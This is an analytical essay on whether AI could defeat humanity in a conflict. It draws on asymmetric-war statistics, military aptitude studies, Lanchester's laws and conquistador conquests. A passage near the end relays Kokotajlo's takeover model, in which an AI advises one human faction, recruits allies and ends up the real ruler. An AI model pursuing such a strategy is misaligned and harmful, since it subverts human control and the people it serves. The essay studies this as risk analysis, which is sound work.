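The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. In 16 months, AI had gone from matching the best high-school students to solving the most famous open problem in mathematics. Hardly anyone had expected this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and experienced forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

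The Riemann proof alone doesn't show that AI is far above the human range. Alpöge is a professional mathematician, and mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that draft is correct, a human proved the same theorem at about the same time. The 706 results are stronger evidence, because no human mathematician produces theorems at close to that rate.

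Progress in other fields has been less even. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses technical and scientific benchmarks to place the best AI models above average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own fields in 2025. It forecasts that models will reach the level of the top human performers around October 2027, though in mathematics they did so about a year before that date. In July 2026, Margondai, Rader and colleagues found in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that humans still had decisive advantages in reliability over long tasks, learning from few examples and solving novel problems. AI results in mathematics that autumn have made the last of these doubtful. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to solve novel problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan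 a wedding.

### What a crossing time measures

How long AI takes to cross the range of human ability depends on both the width of the range and the speed of progress, and that speed has changed a great deal. Engineers took about 49 years to get chess programs from beginner to superhuman level, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play within hours of training. Human chess ability varied as much as before, but DeepMind had a better method and far more computing power, as do the companies now working on mathematics.

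The answer also depends on where the range starts. For Go, Slate Star Codex counts 20 years from programs that lost to children playing with a heavy handicap to a program that beat a world champion, but only six months if the count starts at the first win against a professional. Grace's figure of more than 30 years starts from adult beginners. All three starting points are defensible, so someone who wants the human range to look narrow can choose the one that gives the shortest time.

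The similarity between human brains is also not evidence of how fast AI should cross the range of human ability. Grace compares humans to a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some of which barely move because of a broken part. Fixing a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon, while designing the first car that can exceed two miles an hour took far longer. Less able people may mostly be like the broken cars. Harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, and this balance would leave people varying in ability however hard it was to design a better brain. If so, the short distance between the village idiot and Einstein on Yudkowsky's line would be little guide to the work needed to build either.

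How long AI takes to cross the range of human ability affects how long human wars will remain a fair guide to fighting an AI. In chess, programs stayed within the human range for decades. If AI improves at military planning as quickly as it has at mathematics, that period might last a year or two. But planning a war gives far less feedback than checking a proof, which is a reason to expect slower progress.

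### Ability and earnings within one society

The most able people don't appear to have most of the power, although we might expect them to if human ability varied widely. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 percent of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. That extra income is useful, but not enough to let anyone take over a town.

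Grace attributes most of what people can do to the society around them. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is far more powerful because he has other people's accumulated discoveries and a society that coordinates with him. A genius next door to Bob has access to the same things and lives much as he does.

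This is good evidence that individual ability brings only modest power to people who must gain it through jobs and markets. It is weaker evidence about conflict, because courts and police stop clever people from taking their neighbors' houses, and many able people choose work that pays badly. An enemy in a war would not face such restraints. Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing what humanity has written down and at coordinating with each other, which are the advantages that separate Bob from Alice.

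### Test scores and soldiers

Armed forces have better evidence on ability in military work, because they test recruits and then watch them perform. American recruits take the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which measures verbal and mathematical skills. Scores are percentiles among young Americans, which the services sort into categories from I (highest) to V (lowest).

*Are Smart Tankers Better?* (Scribner et al., 1986) found that tank crews shot better on a firing range when their commanders and gunners had higher AFQT scores. *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, RAND, 1992) tested operators in simulated air battles and reported that a difference of one AFQT category mattered at least as much as a year of experience.

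In another RAND study of the same year, *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, Winkler, Fernandez and Polich had three-person teams set up and operate a communications system. Teams whose average score was in the middle of category IIIA, just above the national average, succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for teams in the middle of category IIIB, just below the national average.

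Those two averages are at about the 57th and 40th percentiles, which are only 0.43 standard deviations apart on a bell curve. The difference in success corresponds to about 0.41 standard deviations of performance. So a difference of one standard deviation in ability corresponds to a difference of almost one standard deviation in performance, a much stronger effect than we would expect from the correlations with IQ in everyday life. However, the task was technical and involved no enemy.

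The largest American experience with low scorers was Project 100,000, which McNamara began in 1966. It lowered the entrance standards and brought in about 350,000 men over five years, most of them between the 10th and 30th percentiles. The political scientist Kelly Greenhill wrote in *Don't Dumb Down the Army* (2006) that they were seven to nine times as likely as their peers to need remedial training. Hamilton Gregory's *McNamara's Folly* (2015) puts their death rate in Vietnam at three times that of other American troops. The comparison is confounded because many of the men had little schooling, and the services sent a large share of them to the infantry, where anyone was more likely to die.

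### From soldiers to armies

These effects are large, but most of the variation between individuals averages out in large groups, so the smarter army may win less often than we might expect. With 10,000 people on each side, chance differences between the armies' averages are only a hundredth as large as those between individuals.

The rest comes from systematic differences, such as schooling, nutrition and recruitment. An army that takes only the more able half of its population has an average ability 0.8 standard deviations higher than an army that takes everyone. Few armies can be that selective in a long war, and an enemy can be selective too.

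Suppose that opposing armies typically differ in average ability by a tenth of an individual's standard deviation, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that ability matters as much in battle as it did in the communications study. The smarter army would then have an advantage of about a tenth of a standard deviation in the result, and would win about 54 percent of the time. A historian would hardly notice so small an advantage, even though ability strongly affects how every team in both armies performs.

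Average ability matters more for some military tasks than for others. Some tasks depend on total effort, so one exceptional person changes little. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace points out that it took that long even with John von Neumann's help. Other tasks depend on the best person available. If nobody in a country can break a cipher, adding more people of the same ability may not help. But big countries are also similar in how able their best people are. If ability follows a bell curve, the ablest person among ten million should be less than half a standard deviation ahead of the ablest among one million. Whether a government finds that person and listens to them probably matters more, and that depends on how it is organized.

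Grace's distinction matters for AI because a superintelligence may not be like adding one more brilliant recruit. She writes that systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. Copies of a system better than the best human would also have much higher average ability than any human staff, and adding more copies would not shrink the gap.

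Nobody has a usable measure of the cognitive gap between the two sides of a real war. The AFQT, the US military's aptitude test, ranks Americans against other Americans, so it can't be used to compare them with the Viet Cong. Published tables of average IQ by country rely on small or unrepresentative samples for many places, and the scores partly reflect schooling and familiarity with tests. Even a perfect national average would be little help in estimating the ability of the few hundred people who plan a war, and judging those people by whether they won would be circular. Historians can count troops, guns and money on both sides, so the statistics of unequal wars are about those instead.

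## Statistics of wars between unequal sides

In wars since 1800 between sides of very unequal size, the larger side has won about 70 percent of the time. Its win rate fell from 88 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 49 percent in the second half of the twentieth. These figures may be less encouraging for anyone facing a stronger enemy than they sound, because they depend on how researchers define strength and leave out every confrontation in which the weaker side gave in without a war.

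### What each side has at stake

France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of 15,000. After 1946 nearly 200,000 French troops could not hold it, and later 500,000 Americans could not save South Vietnam. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) points out that the Vietnamese could not invade France or the United States, so they could never have defeated either one militarily. The battle of Dien Bien Phu involved only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina, but losing it in 1954 persuaded France to give up.

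Mack's explanation was that the Vietnamese had far more at stake. They were fighting a total war for their own country, while the Americans were fighting a limited one and even at its peak sent less than a quarter of one percent of their population. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's 1969 remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." In Mack's account, a government has to weigh a war that isn't about survival against its other goals, and casualties and taxes then divide the country until its leaders withdraw.

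If this is right, strong states should be much harder to wear down when they care about the outcome. The Soviet Union quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, both of which it considered essential to its security. Mack also expected settler governments, such as Rhodesia's, to be more formidable in many ways than the far more powerful countries the settlers came from, because the settlers had nowhere to withdraw to.

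Mack compared about a dozen conflicts, which he thought were too few for statistical tests. Stakes are also hard to measure separately from results, because a government that withdraws will look afterwards as if it never cared much.

If insurgents win by exhausting the enemy's voters and politicians, their victories are poor evidence about fighting an AI that has neither. Dictatorships can also be worn down, as Portugal's was when its ruling elite split over its wars in Africa. A single superintelligence might have no elite to split, but a group of AI systems with different goals might split.

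### Counting the wars

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft made the count that Mack had thought impossible. He took 197 wars fought between 1800 and 1998, mostly from the Correlates of War project, a standard political science database. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because big states have other commitments, and kept a war only if the halved figure was at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops, which gives a ratio of about 50 to 1 after halving.

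The threshold amounts to 10 to 1 before halving. A country passes it with only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many troops as its enemy, because the two ratios are multiplied.

Arreguín-Toft updated the win rates in a 2005 book with the same title. The last column of the table below comes from the 2001 article.

| Period | Wars | Strong side won | Sides took opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
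| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The fall in the strong side's win rate is too large to be chance, even with so few wars. But the weak side did not win all the others. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars, including the Korean War, as losses for the strong side.

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation was strategy. A side taking a direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces or stop them from taking territory. A side taking an indirect approach tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla war if it is the weak side, or through "barbarism", such as killing civilians, putting them in camps or bombing cities, if it is the strong side. Arreguín-Toft argued that when both sides take the same approach, nothing offsets the strong side's advantage and it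 wins quickly, but that when they take opposite approaches, the war drags on and the strong side's public or elite loses patience. Strong sides won 76 percent of the same-approach wars, while weak sides won 63 percent of the opposite-approach wars. The opposite-approach wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the same-approach wars.

The 63 percent figure comes from only 22 wars, of which the weak side won 14, and some of the classifications are debatable. When the strong side changed its approach during a war, Arreguín-Toft classified the war by the last approach it used. The British failed for a long time to defeat Boer guerrillas in South Africa by direct attack, then put Boer civilians in concentration camps and won, so the war counts as a same-approach victory. This rule favors the theory, because a strong side that keeps changing its approach until one works is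 classified by the one that worked. Arreguín-Toft classifies Vietnam as an opposite-approach war in a footnote but as a same-approach war in the appendix. The appendix also lists the French defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan as same-approach wars, which the strong side should have won according to the theory.

Strategy also explains little of the decline in the strong side's win rate. Opposite-approach wars became more common by about 16 percentage points, and the strong side lost them about 39 points more often than other wars. Multiplying these figures gives an expected fall of about 6 points, but the actual fall was 39. Something else must have changed, because strong sides also lost same-approach wars more often. According to the appendix, they lost 2 of the 30 that began before 1850 and 12 of the 30 that began in 1950 or later.

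### Machines against guerrillas

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, thought the other factor was mechanization. They objected that Arreguín-Toft had mixed guerrilla wars with conventional ones, whose results may have different causes. Their own dataset contains 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 in which the rebels used guerrilla methods, at least 1,000 people died in battle, and each side had at least 100 casualties. They counted a conflict as a government win if the government made no political concessions, a loss if it gave the rebels nearly everything they wanted, and a draw otherwise.

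Great powers won 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent after it. Weaker states had a similar decline, from 80 percent to 33 percent. Enterline and Magagnoli, in *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, found a smaller decline in 66 campaigns by foreign powers, from 72 percent before 1946 to 48 percent afterwards. They counted military success, and a power can succeed militarily but still give up the country.

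Lyall and Wilson's explanation is that modern armies' technology leaves them knowing less about the local population. Nineteenth-century armies took most of their food and other supplies from the people around them, often by force, and learned who was who through constant contact with villagers. A modern army brings its own fuel and spare parts, lives on large bases and patrols in vehicles, so it learns much less about the population. It then has trouble telling insurgents from everyone else, and makes new enemies when it punishes the wrong people.

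To test this, they divided the number of soldiers in each army by its number of armored vehicles. In wars since 1918, going from the least mechanized quarter of armies to the most mechanized cut the expected chance of victory by about 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 89 percent. The result held when they compared wars within the same decade, so it isn't just because mechanization and win rates both changed over time. Since 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters in a war won 4 of 32 wars, and the others won 41 of 103.

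The helicopter figures are weaker evidence than they look, because governments are more likely to send helicopters to wars that are going badly. The vehicle figures partly avoid this problem, because Lyall and Wilson counted each army's vehicles the year before the war began. But states with many vehicles may also differ from other states in ways that nobody measured.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one armored vehicle for every ten soldiers and mostly patrolled in them. The 101st Air Assault Division had one vehicle, usually an unarmored Humvee, for every 68 soldiers. The 101st ran 200 to 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot, while the 4th's larger task force averaged 169. The 101st got better information and had more success, although its area was bigger and had almost twice as many people. However, the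 4th had to control Saddam Hussein's home town. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive.

### How an army uses what it has

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle found that the standard measures of military capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting who wins conventional wars. He attributes much of the difference in outcomes to "force employment", the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its troops and weapons. By 1918, the armies of the First World War had learned to survive modern firepower through cover, dispersion, and close cooperation between infantry and artillery. As weapons have improved since then, armies that can't do this have become easier and easier to destroy, while those that can have continued to fare about as well against each other.

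Better technology can matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on how skilled both sides are. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2006) summarizes Biddle as arguing that the coalition's technology would probably have won the 1991 Gulf War on its own, but that it took technology and skill together to keep the coalition's losses so low. The post also reports a student's objection that in 1950 the Chinese army drove the Americans back in Korea with far greater numbers, even though the Americans had better technology and used their forces better.

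Range restriction may partly explain why Biddle found that material strength predicts the winner about as well as a coin flip, while Arreguín-Toft found that the strong side usually wins. Many conventional wars are between fairly similar states, whereas Arreguín-Toft looked only at large differences in strength. This gives some support to the reasoning behind the narrow-range argument, although the range here is in numbers of troops and people.

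Force employment is also the closest any of these studies comes to measuring how well a side thinks, but it isn't very close. The methods Biddle describes have been in military manuals for about a century, and any general can read them. Armies that don't use them usually lack the training or have governments that fear competent officers, so the gap between armies is mostly organizational.

### What counts as strong

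Nobody in this literature measured intelligence. The studies differ in what they used for strength:

| Study | Cases | Measure of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Mack | About a dozen conflicts | Conventional military capability, judged case by case |
| Arreguín-Toft | 197 wars | Troops multiplied by population |
| Lyall and Wilson | 286 insurgencies | Share of the world's troops, military spending, iron production, energy use and population; mechanization measured separately |
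| Biddle | Conventional wars only | Numbers and technology, compared with force employment |

Arreguín-Toft left technology out of his measure of power, treating it as a multiplier instead. In the Second Opium War of 1856–1860, British and French forces with modern weapons defeated China and took Beijing. China had far more people and soldiers, so the dataset records the war as a win for the weaker side. It does the same for Japan's victory over China in 1895 and Israel's over its Arab neighbors in 1967. In all three wars, the side counted as weaker was better organized, and in the first two it also had better weapons.

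Anyone who cites these statistics to show that a less advanced side can often win is therefore counting some wars that the more advanced side won. These wars are too few to explain the whole decline in the strong side's win rate, but they make the overall figure of about 30 percent too high as an estimate of how often the less advanced side wins or holds out.

### The wars that never happened

A more serious problem is that a dataset of wars includes only confrontations in which both sides fought. Arreguín-Toft's list includes Hungary in 1956, where people fought and lost. It leaves out Czechoslovakia in 1968, where the gap in strength was just as hopeless, because the Czechoslovak army stayed in its barracks when the Soviet Union and its allies invaded.

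The bargaining theory of war explains why such cases are missing. Its standard statement is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon starts from the fact that war is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. The strong side would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost it *c* and the weak side *k*. On average the strong side would gain *p* − *c* from war, and the weak side 1 − *p* − *k*. Both would therefore prefer any settlement that gives the strong side a share between

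$$p - c \quad \text{and} \quad p + k$$

If the strong side's chance of winning, *p*, is 0.98 and each side would lose 0.05 of the territory's value by fighting, the weak side can expect −0.03 from a war, so it would do better to hand over the whole territory. Wars still happen, often because the two sides disagree about *p* or because one can't trust the other to keep a bargain. But a very wide gap in strength makes it harder to be wrong about who would win.

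An invented example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose there are 200 confrontations, half with a moderate gap in strength and half with a hopeless one. If all of them led to war, the weak side would win 40 of the moderate cases and 2 of the hopeless ones. Now suppose only 80 of the moderate cases lead to war, and that these are typical of their group. Only 10 of the hopeless cases do, and in these the weak side has some hidden advantage, such as mountains or a secret ally. Both of the weak side's wins in the hopeless group come from these 10 cases.

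| Gap | Confrontations | Weak side's wins if all fought | Wars fought | Weak side's wins on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 100 | 40 (40%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Hopeless | 100 | 2 (2%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Total | 200 | 42 (21%) | 90 | 34 (38%) |

A historian with the list of 90 wars would conclude that the weak side wins 38 percent of the time, but the true figure is 21 percent. The error is much larger for the hopeless gap, where the weak side appears to win ten times as often as it really would.

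The rules for including wars make the bias stronger. Lyall and Wilson's requirement of 100 casualties on each side excludes uprisings that the government put down almost without loss. They admit that their 105 cases from before 1900 are surely an undercount, especially of wars in which the government destroyed the insurgents and their whole society. They note that adding the missing cases would raise governments' nineteenth-century win rate even higher, which would make the fall since then steeper.

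The strong side's choices also distort the record, sometimes in the opposite direction. A careful government avoids wars it expects to lose, so weak countries that would have defended themselves well may never be attacked. Yuri Zhukov, who studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, mentions the argument that democracies win more often partly because they choose their wars more carefully. A state that cares little about a war will start it only if it looks easy, which adds easy victories to the record. But if the war turns out to be hard, the state gives up, which adds defeats that a more determined state could have avoided. We can't tell from a list of wars how these effects balance out.

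People who expect to be killed if they submit have no reason to give in, however bad the odds. If humanity faced extinction in a war with a superintelligence, it would presumably fight whether or not it had an advantage such as mountains or a secret ally. Its chances would then be closer to the 2 percent in the example than to the 20 percent. Those numbers are invented, but historical win rates probably do overstate the weaker side's chances in this kind of war.

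### Why the strong side's win rate fell

Strong states' technological lead grew while their win rate fell. In the 1820s, European armies in colonial wars had muskets and cannon, and their opponents often had muskets too. By the 1960s, the strong side had jets and helicopters, while guerrillas had mostly rifles and mines. If a technological lead were enough to win, the strong side should have won more often as its lead grew.

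Perhaps the stronger side's lead grew mainly in abilities that are of little use against guerrillas. Jets are very good at destroying an army in the open, but very bad at finding out who in a village is hiding a rifle. This would fit both Lyall and Wilson's results and the Gulf War, where the enemy's army was in the open. The lead may even have shrunk at close range, where it mattered most, because automatic rifles gave guerrillas far more firepower than earlier generations had.

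The wars also changed in ways that had little to do with weapons. Lyall and Wilson found that in wars since 1918, substantial outside support for the rebels, in the form of both supplies and a refuge in a neighboring country, cut the government's expected chance of victory by 87 percent. Being a foreign occupier cut it by 59 percent. Both effects were larger than that of mechanization, though all three estimates are imprecise. During the Cold War, rebels could ask two superpowers for weapons, and nationalism gave people a reason to resist foreign rule.

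A superintelligence would presumably seem at least as foreign as any occupier. But humanity as a whole has no neighbor that could supply it or give it refuge, unless another AI took humanity's side. Later insurgents owed much of their success to outside help, so their success is not a good guide to how people would do without it.

The falling win rate is good evidence that a growing technological lead does not by itself bring durable control over a population. It is not direct evidence about a cognitive gap, though greater intelligence might have helped armies correct one mistake. For most of a century, they kept adding vehicles while losing the wars in which vehicles hurt them. Lyall and Wilson argue that factories, training and ideas about what a modern army should look like had locked states into this approach. Some American officers in Vietnam and Iraq did understand the problem. A smarter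 side might have seen it sooner, but to do better it would also have had to be able to change its army.

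## Conquests by very small forces

Some wars were won by the side with far fewer people. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three examples from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI could take over the world without an enormous advantage. He was responding to a model of takeover in which an AI starts in a laboratory with very few resources, and so needs godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls this model simplistic. The conquistadors won even though they began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they attacked and often fought among themselves.

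### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest and took the emperor hostage. He then left to fight a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which had come to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition, and added the survivors to his army. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and the city fell on August 13. The historian Matthew Restall, in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), similarly puts the Spanish share of the besiegers at under 1 percent, and says that campaigns in and around the former empire went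 on for another 26 years.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with even fewer men, 167, and no native allies, according to Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). At the town of Cajamarca, they surprised and crushed the emperor Atahualpa's bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor. Pizarro collected a ransom of 13 tons of silver and over 6 tons of gold, then executed Atahualpa in 1533. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, 190 conquistadors in the city of Cuzco held out for a year against an army of more than 100,000, though Hoffman notes that they had native help. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

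Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese governor in Asia from 1509 to 1515, wanted to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, where the defenders had nearly twenty times as many men. His attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (De Jesus, 2021) dates the capture of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, to 1515. Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513 is therefore too generous.

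### Where the advantage came from

Kokotajlo doubts that better equipment alone explains these victories. He imagines Cortés giving all his weapons to 500 local warriors, training them and going home. The warriors would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo does not think they would have taken over Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the conquistadors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes mostly to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing African ports, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Hoffman says over half of Pizarro's men had probably fought Native Americans before.

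If Kokotajlo is right, there was little or no cognitive gap in any of the three cases. The conquerors had advantages in technology, organization and, in one respect, information. Although they knew less about the country than their opponents did, they knew more about what happens when a foreign expedition meets an unfamiliar state.

The technological gap may have been larger than Kokotajlo suggests, at least in the Americas. The Aztecs and Incas had no horses and no iron, so a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages over them. Guns mattered less, and De Jesus quotes military historian John Guilmartin's view that the Spanish could probably have overthrown the Incas without gunpowder. Kokotajlo's claim is easier to defend if it is about how large the gap looked from the equipment alone. Both armies in Mexico consisted mostly of men on foot with hand weapons, and many of the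 Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Someone comparing lists of equipment might have expected the Spanish to beat a few times their number, but not to conquer an empire.

### Lanchester's two laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better a small force has to be to beat a large one. This depends on how many people can fight at once.

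His linear law describes fighting that is one against one, as in a narrow pass where the rest of each army waits its turn. Let *S* be the size of the small force, *L* the size of the large one, and *e* the number of opponents that each soldier in the small force defeats, on average, before falling. The small force wins if

$$eS > L$$

At odds of ten to one, each of its soldiers has to be worth more than ten opponents.

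The square law describes fighting in which everyone can fire at everyone. If each soldier in the small force puts opponents out of action at a rate *a*, and each soldier in the large force does so at a rate *b*, the two armies shrink as follows:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -aS, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = -bL$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives *bL dL* = *aS dS*, which means that *aS*² − *bL*² stays constant throughout the battle. The small force wins if this quantity is positive, or in other words if

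$$\frac{a}{b} > \left(\frac{L}{S}\right)^2$$

At odds of ten to one, each soldier in the smaller force now has to be more than a hundred times as effective as an opponent for that force to win. If the soldiers on both sides were equally effective, the smaller force would lose ten times as many people per minute as the larger one. Because it also has only a tenth as many people, it would lose a hundred times as large a share of its force each minute.

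Pizarro faced odds of 30 to 1 or more at Cajamarca. To match the Inca force, each of his men would have had to be worth 30 to 36 opponents under the linear law, or 900 to 1,300 under the square law. The linear law fits better, because the Spanish fought mostly with swords and lances, and an Inca soldier could hurt only a Spaniard within reach. Even 30 is probably too high, because both laws assume that the armies keep fighting, whereas Pizarro's horsemen scattered the Inca foot soldiers and cut them down as they fled.

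Cortés's battles with Tlaxcala in September 1519 fall between the two laws. Tlaxcala was an independent state that the Aztecs had failed to conquer. Its archers and slingers could aim at the same few Spaniards from many directions, as in the square law, but in hand-to-hand fighting most of the Tlaxcalans had to wait behind those in front. At odds of ten to one, each Spaniard would therefore have needed to be between ten and a hundred times as effective as an opponent. Armor helped by making arrows less deadly.

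Cortés never had to destroy the Tlaxcalan army, however, because Tlaxcala's rulers decided to stop fighting. The anthropologist Ross Hassig writes that they made peace after mounting losses and no decisive victory. Their general, Xicotencatl, refused four times to obey the order to stop, and gave in only after the rulers told the army not to obey him and some of the troops left. Kokotajlo thinks Cortés's force came close to annihilation several times, so Xicotencatl may have been right that the Tlaxcalans could beat Cortés.

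Terrain can also shift a battle from the square law toward the linear law. In 1504 a Portuguese garrison defended Cochin, on India's southwest coast, against the ruler of Calicut. Some chroniclers gave him 80,000 men against as few as 100 Portuguese. De Jesus reports a more skeptical estimate of at most 5,000 against about 130 Portuguese and the small army of Cochin. The attackers had to come through narrow openings among rivers and swamps, so only a few of them could fight at a time while the Portuguese fired on them.

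Some of these forces were too heavily outnumbered for fighting skill and terrain alone to explain their success. For 190 men to match 100,000 at Cuzco, each would have had to be worth more than 500 opponents under the linear law, or about 277,000 under the square law. Walls and narrow streets help a defender a great deal, but the conquistadors' native allies must have mattered too.

The laws also show why a divided enemy is easier to beat. Suppose 100 soldiers face 1,000 under the square law. If the 1,000 attack together, the 100 must be over a hundred times as effective to win, but if they come in ten groups of 100, one after another, just over ten times is enough. Recruiting some of the enemy is better still. A force of 500 has no hope against 50,000, but if half of the 50,000 change sides, the odds are about even.

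### Smallpox

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Smallpox and other Old World infections killed enormous numbers of Native Americans, who had no immunity. Barnett argued that an epidemic on that scale also kills leaders and breaks the chain of command. If that is why Cortés and Pizarro won, their victories are weak evidence of what a small force can do to a healthy society.

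Kokotajlo replied that even if 90 percent of the population had died, the conquistadors would still have faced far larger societies, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. *Conquerors* (2016), a review of Roger Crowley's history of the Portuguese empire, makes the same point about Albuquerque. Kokotajlo added that such conquests may need "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long history books.

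Historians give him some support. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520, more than a year after Cortés allied with Tlaxcala and took the emperor hostage. It killed Cortés's allies as well as a new Aztec king, and enough Aztec warriors survived to make the siege last three months. In Peru, an epidemic killed the previous Inca ruler and helped start a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived, but Hoffman cites doubts that the epidemic was smallpox.

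Disease may better explain what happened after the victories. An epidemic that kills the same share of two native armies leaves the odds between them unchanged, but it makes the Spanish stronger relative to both. At the end of the siege, the 1,000 Spaniards were far outnumbered by their allies, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them. Breaking those treaties would have been harder if the allies' populations had been growing. Hoffman points out, though, that the population fell partly because of the conquest itself, through war, forced labor and the breakup of families.

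### Native allies

Restall's figure of under 1 percent is a more serious problem for the story that a small force beat an empire. By the last siege, the two sides were roughly equal in number, and most of the attackers were former subjects of the Aztecs. These former subjects also made their own decisions. After the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in late June 1521 and executed them on top of the main temple, tens of thousands of the attackers went home. They came back in July, when the city was close to falling. Restall therefore sees the war as mainly Mexican, though he grants that two years of Spanish massacres and slave raids had created the disruption that led to it.

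The allies had their own reasons for fighting. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Mesoamerican empires usually taxed the states they conquered but did not try to run them. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably expect that helping to replace the Aztecs would leave them in charge of their own affairs, and they did keep some autonomy for the rest of the century. The rulers of Huejotzingo, another allied city, reminded the Spanish king of their loyalty in a 1560 letter, which Restall quotes in *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012): "we never abandoned or left them".

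Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were essential and makes them part of his argument. In his talk he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. Each victory attracts allies for the next fight, so a conqueror never has to beat everyone at once. An AI could do the same by advising one group of humans in a war against others, and it might be the real ruler by the time its side won.

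This is a good answer to the objection, but it means the case shows 500 men joining a conflict among millions and winning, rather than 500 men defeating millions. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the quarreling Spaniards off against each other instead, and admits that cunning is only part of the answer. Another part may be that more Spaniards could keep arriving, while no Mexican army could attack Spain.

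### Picked cases

These examples could be cherry-picked, since anyone can find unlikely victories by searching history. Kokotajlo replies that his three conquerors came from the same small region within about 25 years, which would be a strange coincidence if they had just been lucky. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so he did not pick two successes from a long list of similar targets. When he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted a third case from around the same time, and he found Albuquerque that same morning.

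The prediction is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a search for successful conquerors leaves out the failed ones. The three cases are also not independent, since Pizarro imitated Cortés. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. Some expeditions lost to the inhabitants. Juan Ponce de León, for example, tried to found a colony in Florida in 1521 and died of a wound he received in the fighting there.

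If we count all these parties as failed conquests, Cortés and Pizarro were two successes in 8 to 14 attempts, a success rate of roughly 14 to 25 percent. That is much lower than two out of two, but still much higher than most people would guess for a few hundred men attacking an empire. A risk of that size would be alarming if the target were humanity.

### Ports and empires

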